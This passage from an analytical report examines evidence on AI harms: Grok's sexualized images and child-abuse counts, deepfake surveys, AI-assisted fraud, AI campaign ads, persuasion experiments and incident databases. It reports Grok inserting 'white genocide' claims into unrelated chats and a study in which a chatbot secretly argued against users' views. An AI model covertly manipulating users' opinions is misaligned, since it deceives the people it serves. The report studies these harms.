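or about 190 a minute, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts it. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

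With a sample this large, chance could shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. It is also hard to tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether people had consented to the edits. The number of victims could be lower than three million, since some users may have edited pictures of themselves and one woman could appear in many images. But the requests that Conger and colleagues describe leave little doubt that a great many of the people shown had not consented.

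X first held users responsible and warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. It limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical barriers to undressing people on January 14, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. xAI and X also banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes, and blocked the feature in places where it was illegal. The separate Grok app reportedly kept undressing people after X restricted the feature. The companies needed only about two weeks to add these barriers, so they could presumably have added them before launch.

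In January 2026, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. It can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On January 26, the European Union began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the network, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its case in October. One user, a Pennsylvania man, is also accused of using Grok to create child sexual abuse material.

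The episode counts against Gawdat's view that governments should regulate how people use AI and not how it is designed. Prosecutors could not pursue all the users behind millions of images, but the company could restrict the feature for everyone at once.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them, began monitoring AI-generated material in 2023. These are its counts of realistic AI-generated material, with its total for all confirmed reports, AI or not, in the last row:

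| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| AI-generated still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Reports containing AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | – |
| All confirmed reports | 291,730 | 312,030 | – |

IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports a 26,385 percent increase in AI videos. The percentage is not very informative because the count started from only 13, but the growth was real. Confirmed reports of all kinds rose by only 7 percent, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so a heavier caseload cannot explain it. The IWF classed 65 percent of the AI videos in the most severe legal category.

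IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 images and videos in 2025, only 14 percent more than the year before. Because videos increased, this total implies that still images fell by about a third, although the IWF writes of an "exponential" increase in volume. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that analysts then found more of this material in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

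The image count probably depends heavily on what analysts happen to find, since some creators make large sets of pictures of the same child. Offenders are unlikely to have lost interest for a year and then regained it. Finding one such set has less effect on the number of reports, which rose by 154 percent in 2025 according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The IWF may also be missing more AI material as the technology improves. Its analysts often recognize a fake only because they know the victim from earlier photographs, and they would count any fake they missed as a real photograph.

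AI-generated images made up 1 percent of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The total number of reports rose along with the AI material, so the figures show no sign that AI images are replacing photographs of real abuse, which might have reduced harm. Many of the AI images also harm real children directly, because offenders train models on photographs of known victims to make new pictures of them.

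### A million reports about something else

American companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts the number of reports connected with generative AI at 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

Amazon filed 1.1 million of the reports for 2025. It had scanned its AI training data for copies of known abuse images and ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on the reporting form. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that none of the 380,000 reports Amazon filed in the first half of the year concerned AI-generated material. Many probably did not concern abuse images at all, because Amazon had deliberately set a loose standard for a match. For six months, journalists and a press release for a Senate bill had presented the surge in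 reports as a surge in AI-made images.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 182,000 of the remaining reports to people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. In about 145,000 of these, users had put an existing abuse file into an AI system, and the report included no written prompt. Only about 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made material. A separate 133,000 reports lacked enough information to tell how anyone had used AI. NCMEC's overview has no such breakdown for 2024, so it is unclear how much of the increase since then is real.

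Changes in the law can also inflate these counts. The REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report the online enticement and sex trafficking of children, and in 2025 reports of enticement rose by 158 percent and reports of trafficking by 323 percent. NCMEC believes the trafficking figures now give a more realistic picture of the crime, but the increase does not mean that trafficking itself quadrupled in a year.

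NCMEC's checks are better evidence than the number of reports. Its staff have labeled more than 158,000 images and videos from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had flagged only about 11,000. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 identified children depicted in such material, in many cases by someone in the child's life. Offenders have therefore depicted at least this many children, though the count is small compared with the millions of reports.

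### Asking possible victims

Surveys don't depend on what companies choose to report. In *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, 6 percent of American teenagers said they had been direct victims of deepfake nudes, and 10 percent said they knew a victim. In a George Mason University survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 18, more than a third said someone had used AI to make sexual images of them without consent, according to Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens*. Growth in the abuse is unlikely to explain a sixfold gap by itself. The surveys probably reached different kinds of teenagers or asked different questions, and neither figure is safe to quote alone until someone works out why they disagree.

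UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) gives the broadest estimate, that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. This total is a projection, although UNICEF writes that the children "disclosed" the abuse. Interviewers surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country, and researchers scaled up the results using population figures and rates of internet use. In the worst-affected countries, 1 in 25 children reported such an image, or about 40 in a sample of 1,000. Given sampling error, the true share could be between about 3 and 5 percent.

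Measuring growth takes repeated surveys, which can mislead if their definitions change. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) found that 34 percent of teenagers had had a sexual interaction online by the old definition, and 45 percent when deepfakes, sexual extortion and the sharing of nude pictures were added. The older types of interaction, such as requests for nude photos, had become less common.

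The best sign of a recent rise among actual victims comes from Report Remove, a British helpline for under-18s whose nude images are online or might end up there. It received 397 reports in 2025 in which the child believed at least some of the images were fake, and 420 in the first half of 2026, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). The monthly rate more than doubled. Some of the increase may be due to the reporting form, which has let children mark an image as fake only since 2025 and includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI in that option.

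### Who is targeted, and why

Girls appeared in 97 percent of the AI-generated abuse images that the IWF assessed in 2025. Children aged 7 to 10 were the largest age group, appearing in 44 percent of the images. About two-thirds of the sexualized images that CCDH attributed to Grok showed women. The people who make such content are more often male. In Common Sense Media's survey of 1,314 American teenagers in the fall of 2025, 11 percent of boys and 4 percent of girls said they had created AI-generated sexual content, though that content included pictures of celebrities and of themselves.

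These figures support the claim that AI reproduces existing misogyny, but mainly through its users. Grok undressed women in photos because people asked it to. A program that worked equally well on both sexes would still produce mostly pictures of women if users mostly submitted photos of women. Researchers could test whether the software adds its own bias by giving it the same neutral request with similar photos of men and women.

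Children in AI-generated abuse images tend to be younger than those in abuse images made without AI, where the largest age group is 11 to 13. The IWF suggests that some image generators have trouble depicting early puberty convincingly, which would explain the difference.

Hostility toward women does not explain every kind of sexual image abuse. In sextortion, criminals threaten to publish sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more. Boys make 95 percent of the sextortion reports that Report Remove receives from British under-18s, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. That figure is not specific to AI, but the IWF worries that gangs will turn to fakes, which would spare them from having to trick boys into sending real pictures. If they do, boys and men could make up a larger share of the victims of AI-generated sexual images.

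### New laws and their effects

In the United States, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025. It makes publishing intimate images of someone without consent a federal crime, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. (NCMEC's free removal service for minors, also called Take It Down, is separate.)

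Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for May to July includes two early criminal cases, one against a New Jersey man who allegedly published hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography and one against a Texas man over deepfake pornography of women. Both entries record allegations, not convictions.

The removal rule helps most when a victim finds a single image and reports it. It would have done much less against Grok, which at its average rate could make about 550,000 more sexualized images in 48 hours. The Act also does not punish someone who makes a fake nude of an adult and keeps it private, because it targets publication.

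Britain has gone further by acting against the tools. Its government has moved to ban "nudification" programs and to make it a crime to create, possess or supply an AI model designed to produce child abuse images. Developing such a model can now bring up to five years in prison, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). But companies still had no legal duty to test their models for this danger before release, according to the IWF's review of 2025. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. At the time of the IWF's review, AI-generated child abuse images were legal in some EU member states, and a directive to criminalize them had not yet passed.

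It is too early to tell whether these laws have reduced harm. The American platform duties are about six months old. The British counts rose in the first half of 2026, but they might have risen more without the laws. Reporting has improved somewhat. NCMEC named xAI among the companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked the information needed to tell where an offense had occurred, but NCMEC then saw significant improvement in early 2026. Better reports help the police find offenders, though they do not prevent the images.

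The Take It Down Act's effect on removal times may be the easiest to measure. In 2025, before platforms' duties under the Act began, companies took an average of 2.6 days to remove images of children after a notice from NCMEC. If platforms comply, victims who file a valid request should wait no more than two days.

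## Fraud and political deception

Scammers and political campaigns also use AI to fake voices, faces and conversations. The FBI can count complaints that mention AI, and researchers can count campaign ads made with it, but neither count measures how many people lost money or changed their vote because of AI.

### How AI helps a swindler

Most AI-assisted fraud uses AI to make old scams more convincing. Scammers can copy a person's voice from a recording and use it to beg a parent for money or order an employee to make a payment. A fake video can show a well-known businessman recommending an investment. Language models write messages tailored to the recipient and can keep up many conversations at once, which suits romance scams that take weeks. They can also fill a fake online shop with product descriptions and reviews. The FBI mentions fake profiles, cloned voices, false identity documents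 and videos that imitate public figures or loved ones, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

### The FBI's first count

The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is the FBI office that takes reports of online crime from the public. Its report for 2025 was the first to count losses involving AI. These are the main figures, with averages and shares calculated from them:

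| | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2% |
| Losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |
| Losses to investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Average loss per complaint | $20,700 | $39,900 | – |

People who mentioned AI in their complaints lost almost twice as much on average as other complainants. This does not mean that AI doubles a swindler's takings, because investment fraud accounts for about 70 percent of the AI-related losses and causes large losses with or without AI. The 72,984 investment complaints in Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) averaged about $118,000 in losses. In all other types of crime combined, only 2 percent of losses involved a mention of AI.

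Total losses rose by 26 percent in 2025, or about $4.3 billion. Even if there had been no AI-related losses in 2024, the $893 million in AI-related losses would explain only about a fifth of the increase. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that losses among Americans over 60 rose faster, by 37 percent to $7.7 billion. More cloned-voice calls to grandparents could account for this, but ordinary investment fraud could explain it just as well. The FBI has published no AI figure for earlier years, so its data can't show how fast AI-assisted fraud is growing.

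### Why attribution is weak

Victims rarely know whether a criminal used AI. A well-written email could come from a language model or from a person who writes well, and a parent who hears their daughter's voice on a bad line may never learn how the caller produced it. The FBI acknowledges that its count of AI-assisted fraud may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

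The count could also include fraud that didn't involve AI, because it covers complaints that "contained references to" AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. A victim may wrongly suspect AI, or may have bought worthless shares in an AI company from a swindler who didn't use AI. iTnews describes the $632 million in investment losses as confirmed AI-assisted fraud, but a mention of AI in a complaint doesn't seem enough to confirm that.

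The FBI's count probably misses more cases of AI use than it wrongly includes, because AI works best in a scam when the victim doesn't notice it. If the true losses involving AI were five times the FBI's figure, they would make up about a fifth of all reported losses. But many of these victims might have fallen for a scam without AI, so it didn't necessarily cause their losses. The FBI's count therefore does little to fill the gap in systematic data that the *Safety Report* describes.

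AI companies can see what a swindler typed into their systems, which victims cannot. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports about accounts they have closed for fraud or propaganda. The reports are useful for learning how criminals work, but each company chooses which cases to publish and has an interest in showing that it catches misuse. It also can't see what people do with models they have downloaded to their own computers. A count of closed accounts may therefore rise because of more crime, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

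### AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms

Political advertisers spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the American midterm elections of November 2026, according to Deck's (2026) *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. About 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The total was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, mainly because spending that year was close to zero. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of it, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

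The number of AI ads the project had found still grew sharply during 2026, from 33 by May, with about $20 million behind them, to 220 by October 11, with $137 million. But AI ads remained a small part of the campaign. The May figure was about 1 percent of all spending on political ads, based on the total in Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. In the two weeks before October 11, Senate races alone drew $463 million in ad spending, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), over three times what the researchers had found for AI ads in all races up to that date.

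Most of that money would presumably have gone to other ads if AI had not existed. The total also doesn't measure deception, because it includes ads that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Other ads were plainly deceptive. In the Texas Senate race, an ad for the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender.

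More than 70 percent of the 220 video ads did not disclose their use of AI. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the real share may be higher, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers. They counted an ad without a disclaimer only if journalists, an advertising tracker or the project's staff noticed the AI. Leaving out the disclaimer is often legal because no federal law requires one, although more than 30 states had passed some kind of law on AI in political ads by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

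### Whether the ads worked

Opinions about the ads' effect changed with the election result. In May, strategists and experts thought the ads appeared to be working, according to The Express Tribune (2026). It also cites a study in which people had trouble recognizing fake videos and changed their opinions because of them. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, by contrast, cites growing evidence that such ads can backfire. After the election, Javaid (2026) concluded in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads had made no difference. Republicans had lost heavily, and Talarico had won in Texas despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates.

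These results are weak evidence either way. Talarico might have won by more without the fake videos, and a party can lose even if its ads gained it some votes. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show an ad in some randomly chosen areas and not in others, then compare the votes.

A fake can also do harm without changing anyone's vote. Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan project's directors, told Rogelberg that candidates may spend time correcting false claims instead of presenting their plans, and that some voters will decide, "I don't know what to believe anymore." According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford thinks AI is speeding up a loss of faith in institutions that had already begun, which makes AI's share of the damage hard to separate from the rest.

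### Chatbots against expert persuaders

An ad is the same for everyone who sees it, whereas a chatbot can answer a person's objections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with several kinds of human persuader. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a chatbot for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The effect is the change compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something unpolitical. These are the results in points:

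| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could earn bonuses for doing well. Forty-three of them then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, but this did not significantly improve their results.

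The AI's main advantage seems to be speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The slower AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of people and models, those that made more claims were more persuasive.

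Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion, and participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. This part of the evidence is only correlational, since nobody randomly assigned the number of false claims. If it holds up, a dishonest campaign would lose little by letting a chatbot invent facts.

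Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money, which is closer to what a swindler does. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. People may be much more careful with their savings than with a small bonus, and the charity was real. The canvassers also had to work by text, so participants couldn't see or hear them.

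Among participants who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less in fraud, where a victim only has to believe the story until the payment goes through.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics for pay. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and its owner secretly wants to change their minds. Such interference has already happened. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

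The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks:

1. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.
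2. The control group used an unmodified chatbot.
3. The last group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The covert arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with the covert arguments and 21 points with the open conversation. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

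Covert persuasion failed partly because people seldom encountered it. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 40 percent had never seen the message. Those who had seen it typically got a passing remark rather than a sustained argument. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the message saw it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

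However, the tenfold difference between the two methods is partly due to when the effects were measured. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward, whereas the survey could come days or weeks after a covert remark. If the 21 points faded as much as the effects in Hackenburg's study did, only about 3 would remain months later. This comparison across different countries and issues is rough, but it suggests that the lasting effects of open and covert persuasion may differ by much less than tenfold.

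Users of the modified chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial risk for any company that tries such a modification. Participants did not send the modified chatbot noticeably fewer messages, but they were paid to use it, so their behavior is a poor guide to what customers would do.

The researchers expected opinions on this issue to move easily, and they would expect smaller effects in a high-profile election. But their instructions were restrained, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive rather than just instruct it. If 30 percent of voters used the same chatbot and it moved them by 1 point on average, the overall result would shift by 0.3 points, enough to decide only a very close race.

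Openly political conversations give a chatbot more opportunity to influence users, but they are rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with its Claude models in late September 2026. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for advice on how to vote. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product does not sway elections, but the researchers found a similar share on their own platform, where about 0.7 percent of conversations concerned the midterms.

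### More of the same, or new victims

AI may mainly let the same offenders do what they already did, but faster and more cheaply, or it may create victims and kinds of harm that would not otherwise exist. The evidence on fraud and politics fits both readings, but for fraud the first has somewhat better support. According to IC3, the costliest types of online crime in 2025 were investment fraud, at $8.6 billion, and business email compromise, at $3 billion. In the latter, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a transfer. Both crimes are older than chatbots, and reports of online crime were rising long before voice cloning became cheap.

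AI could increase the harm from fraud even if the offenders and their crimes stay the same. A swindler who once kept up 10 conversations and can now keep up 100 may find many more victims. The increase will be smaller if several swindlers compete for the same gullible people, or if the public grows more suspicious. AI more clearly creates new victims when people use it to make fake nude images of classmates.

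The most useful evidence on whether AI increases fraud would come from a yearly survey that asked a random sample of people if they had lost money to fraud, including losses they never reported. Counting complaints that mention AI would be less reliable, since the count may rise because victims get better at recognizing AI. If the share of victims in the survey stayed flat while criminals adopted AI, AI would mostly have replaced older tools. If the share rose, researchers could check whether it rose most for crimes that AI makes much easier, such as impersonating a relative, and least for those where AI helps little, such as using a stolen bank card. Police records of how many people a gang cheated before and after it began using AI would help show whether existing offenders were cheating more people or new offenders were appearing.

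For elections, the equivalent figures are how many votes an AI ad changes compared with an ordinary ad of the same cost, and how many people encounter a persuasive chatbot outside an experiment. Current evidence suggests AI ads mostly replace other ads. A chatbot that argues privately with millions of people would be new, but the chatbot in Velez's experiment had little effect.

AI also prevents some fraud. Banks use machine learning to flag unusual payments, and the FBI's loss statistics don't include the thefts this software stops. We lack a figure for how much more money these systems save than the older checks would have, after allowing for honest customers' payments that they block by mistake.

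Persuasion can also work against deception. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than their own open conversation had on views about basic income. These conversations can help only if people start them, an obstacle that also limited the covert chatbot. Auditors could also catch a biased chatbot by regularly asking it the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political. Warning labels on AI messages look less promising. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labels did not make the messages less persuasive, yet most of the new state laws on political ads require disclaimers.

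## Counts of AI incidents

AI incidents are reported events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Yearly totals have risen fast, and people who argue that AI is doing increasing harm often cite them. The totals come mostly from news stories, so they also rise when journalists write more about AI or when the editors who compile them search harder. They aren't adjusted for the number of people using AI, and recorded incidents per user have probably fallen since 2022.

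### Two ways of collecting incidents

Members of the public and experts submit reports to the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, and editors decide whether AI played a large enough part in the event. They combine all the reports of one event into a single numbered incident. Stanford HAI considers these records better than automated ones, but slower to appear and skewed toward English-language media and prominent cases.

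The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor instead. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes its daily procedure:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles in many languages and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 events a day have to do with AI.
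2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm.
3. The models classify each article about an event separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones in the collection and merges any that match.

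The monitor finds many stories that editors would miss, but it can count one story several times. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. The method also changed in November 2024, and the OECD is still reclassifying older entries, so comparisons of counts from before and after that date are unreliable.

### The latest totals

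The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55 percent, according to Stanford HAI. The OECD monitor's count, excluding hazards, peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month. The automated monitor therefore records almost as many incidents in a month as the database's editors do in a year. The January peak may partly reflect worldwide coverage of Grok's sexualized images, especially if the monitor split that story into several events.

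The editors number incidents in the order they add them, which makes it possible to follow their work through 2026. These figures come from the quarterly reviews by Daniel Atherton, one of the editors:

| Period | Incidents added |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |

Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached at least 1697 by late September 2026, according to its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. They had risen by 79 since the end of July, about the same pace as in the previous three months.

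OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,672 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, up from about 17,048 in mid-September, an increase of roughly 32 entries a day. Many of these entries describe no harm. Eight of the 17 newest entries in early December were hazards, including India's test of an attack drone, an investor's warning about human extinction and a cryptocurrency company's new security fund. Two of the eight appear to describe the same speech by the head of the British intelligence service MI6. The entries labeled as incidents also include a romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff stopped before the victim lost any money.

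If about half of all new entries are actual incidents, the monitor now records roughly 500 incidents a month, more than at the January peak. But 17 entries are far too few to establish that share, and some of the growth may come from reclassifying old events.

### What one entry stands for

The editors can add an incident to the database long after it happened. They added Kimberlee Williams's wrongful arrest of June 2021 in mid-2026. At least 12 of the 108 incidents added between November 2025 and January 2026 took place before 2025, one of them in 2020. A year's total therefore keeps growing after the year ends. The latest year has had the least time for incidents to be added, so comparing it with earlier years can understate the increase.

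Deliberate searches can raise the counts. In mid-2026, reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local news, working backward in time. Of the 25 incidents of political manipulation that the editors added between May and July, 14 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs in a place. The number of new incidents rose by 36 percent from the previous quarter, but without the Kosovo entries it would have risen by 22 percent at most. Searches of Balkan news sources had also raised the previous quarter's figure.

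This work makes the database more complete but less useful for measuring trends. Before the search, the database lacked most of the incidents that Kosovo's media had reported, and it presumably still lacks most of those reported in many other countries. A news search also can't find harm that journalists never heard about. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) says the true number of incidents is probably higher than the reported totals.

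The totals also give every incident the same weight. One entry covers a fraud in which 5,000 Swedish investors lost 500 million kronor, and another covers a self-driving car that ran over a cat in San Francisco. The millions of sexualized images that Grok produced also count as one entry.

### Sorting incidents by type and severity

Booth (2026), in TIME's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, describes a tool by Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech and his colleagues that uses a language model to classify the harm in each of the database's incidents from news reports. Reports of malicious use, mainly scams and disinformation, grew the most, to eight times their 2022 level. Incidents in which chatbots harmed their users, for example by reinforcing delusions, also increased. Reports of discrimination and of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025.

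These trends support the claim about misuse, although Atherton attributed part of the overall rise in incidents to closer media attention. The fall in discrimination reports is weak evidence against the claim about growing bias. A victim of a deepfake scam usually finds out and can tell a reporter, but a job applicant rarely knows that a biased program rejected them. The hospital software that underestimated Black patients' needs had been scoring people for years before researchers exposed it. Mylius told Booth that harms to society and to people's rights are less obvious in any single incident but add up.

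Severity is harder to classify than type. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* rates each incident on 13 kinds of harm, with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check of ratings made with an earlier version, which had 10 kinds of harm. Two experts independently rated 10 incidents, and their agreement score was 0.31, which is conventionally called "fair". A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, with large disagreements lowering the score more than small ones.

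Several language models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. That is a low standard, and the comparison favors the models, because ratings two people settle on together are probably less erratic than either person's own. A trend in severe incidents could easily come from how human or machine raters read a few news stories.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) groups the monitor's reports by theme rather than severity. Its 14 themes include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes took up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others came and went. A theme's share can shrink even as its incidents become more common. For example, if privacy incidents rose 30 percent, from 50 out of 200 incidents a month to 65 out of 325,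 their share would fall from 25 to 20 percent.

### The missing denominator

Incident totals are a rough measure of total harm. Estimating harm per use would require dividing them by the number of times people used AI, which nobody records. The OECD instead compares incidents with news coverage, noting on its monitor's page that they have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". This suggests that the count has risen partly because coverage of AI has grown. But news coverage is a poor substitute for use, since news about an AI stock boom or an election fought over AI would lower the share of incidents without making any system safer.

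The number of users is a better denominator, though still a crude one. According to Booth, incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. Working back from 233 in 2024 gives about 104 in 2022:

233 / 1.5² ≈ 104

The 362 incidents recorded in 2025 were about 3.5 times as many as in 2022. The *Safety Report* estimates that almost a billion people used general-purpose AI in late 2025. Incidents per user would have stayed the same only if about 290 million people (a billion divided by 3.5) had used such systems in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the very end of that year, so the real number was almost certainly much lower. If it was 100 million, which is only a guess, recorded incidents per user fell by about 65 percent.

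This calculation includes incidents, such as self-driving car crashes and facial recognition errors, that have little to do with the number of chatbot users. It also leaves out how often each person uses AI. If the average user now uses it more often than in 2022, incidents per use have fallen further than incidents per user.

The change in the rate of incidents relative to use is less certain for the last year of the series. Incidents rose by 55 percent from 2024 to 2025, so the rate fell only if use grew by more than that. If use doubled, the rate fell by 22 percent (1.55 / 2 = 0.78). If use grew by 30 percent, the rate rose by about 20 percent.

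A falling incident rate means lower risk mainly for people who use AI. Many victims of misuse are not users, and their risk depends on the total number of incidents. For example, if millions more people start using chatbots to write emails, the rate may fall, but a student whose classmates might make a fake nude of her is no safer.

### A survey of organizations

Surveys can avoid the dependence on the press. Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey asked business leaders in 2024 and 2025 whether their organizations had experienced AI incidents. In both years, 8 percent said yes. The share who didn't know rose from 3 to 5 percent. The organizations with incidents reported these numbers:

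| Incidents per affected organization | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 42% | 29% |
| 3–5 | 30% | 50% |
| 6–9 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 or more | 11% | 8% |
| Unknown | 5% | 0% |

The survey gives little sign that incidents became more common in companies, in a period when the AI Incident Database grew by 55 percent. Taking the middle of each range, counting "10 or more" as 12 and leaving out the unknowns gives an average of 4.3 incidents per affected organization in 2024 and 4.4 in 2025. Stanford HAI presents the results as an increase because many more of the affected organizations reported three to five incidents, but fewer reported ten or more, and the two changes nearly cancel out.

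The two sources may both be right, because they cover different harms. Companies notice when a system fails and costs them money, but a survey of business leaders will not include voice-cloning scams or most cases in which a hiring program wrongly rejects an applicant. The table is also based on the 8 percent of respondents who reported any incidents, and the survey did not include China. The share of companies that rated their own response to incidents as excellent fell from 28 to 18 percent.

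### Attacks and software flaws

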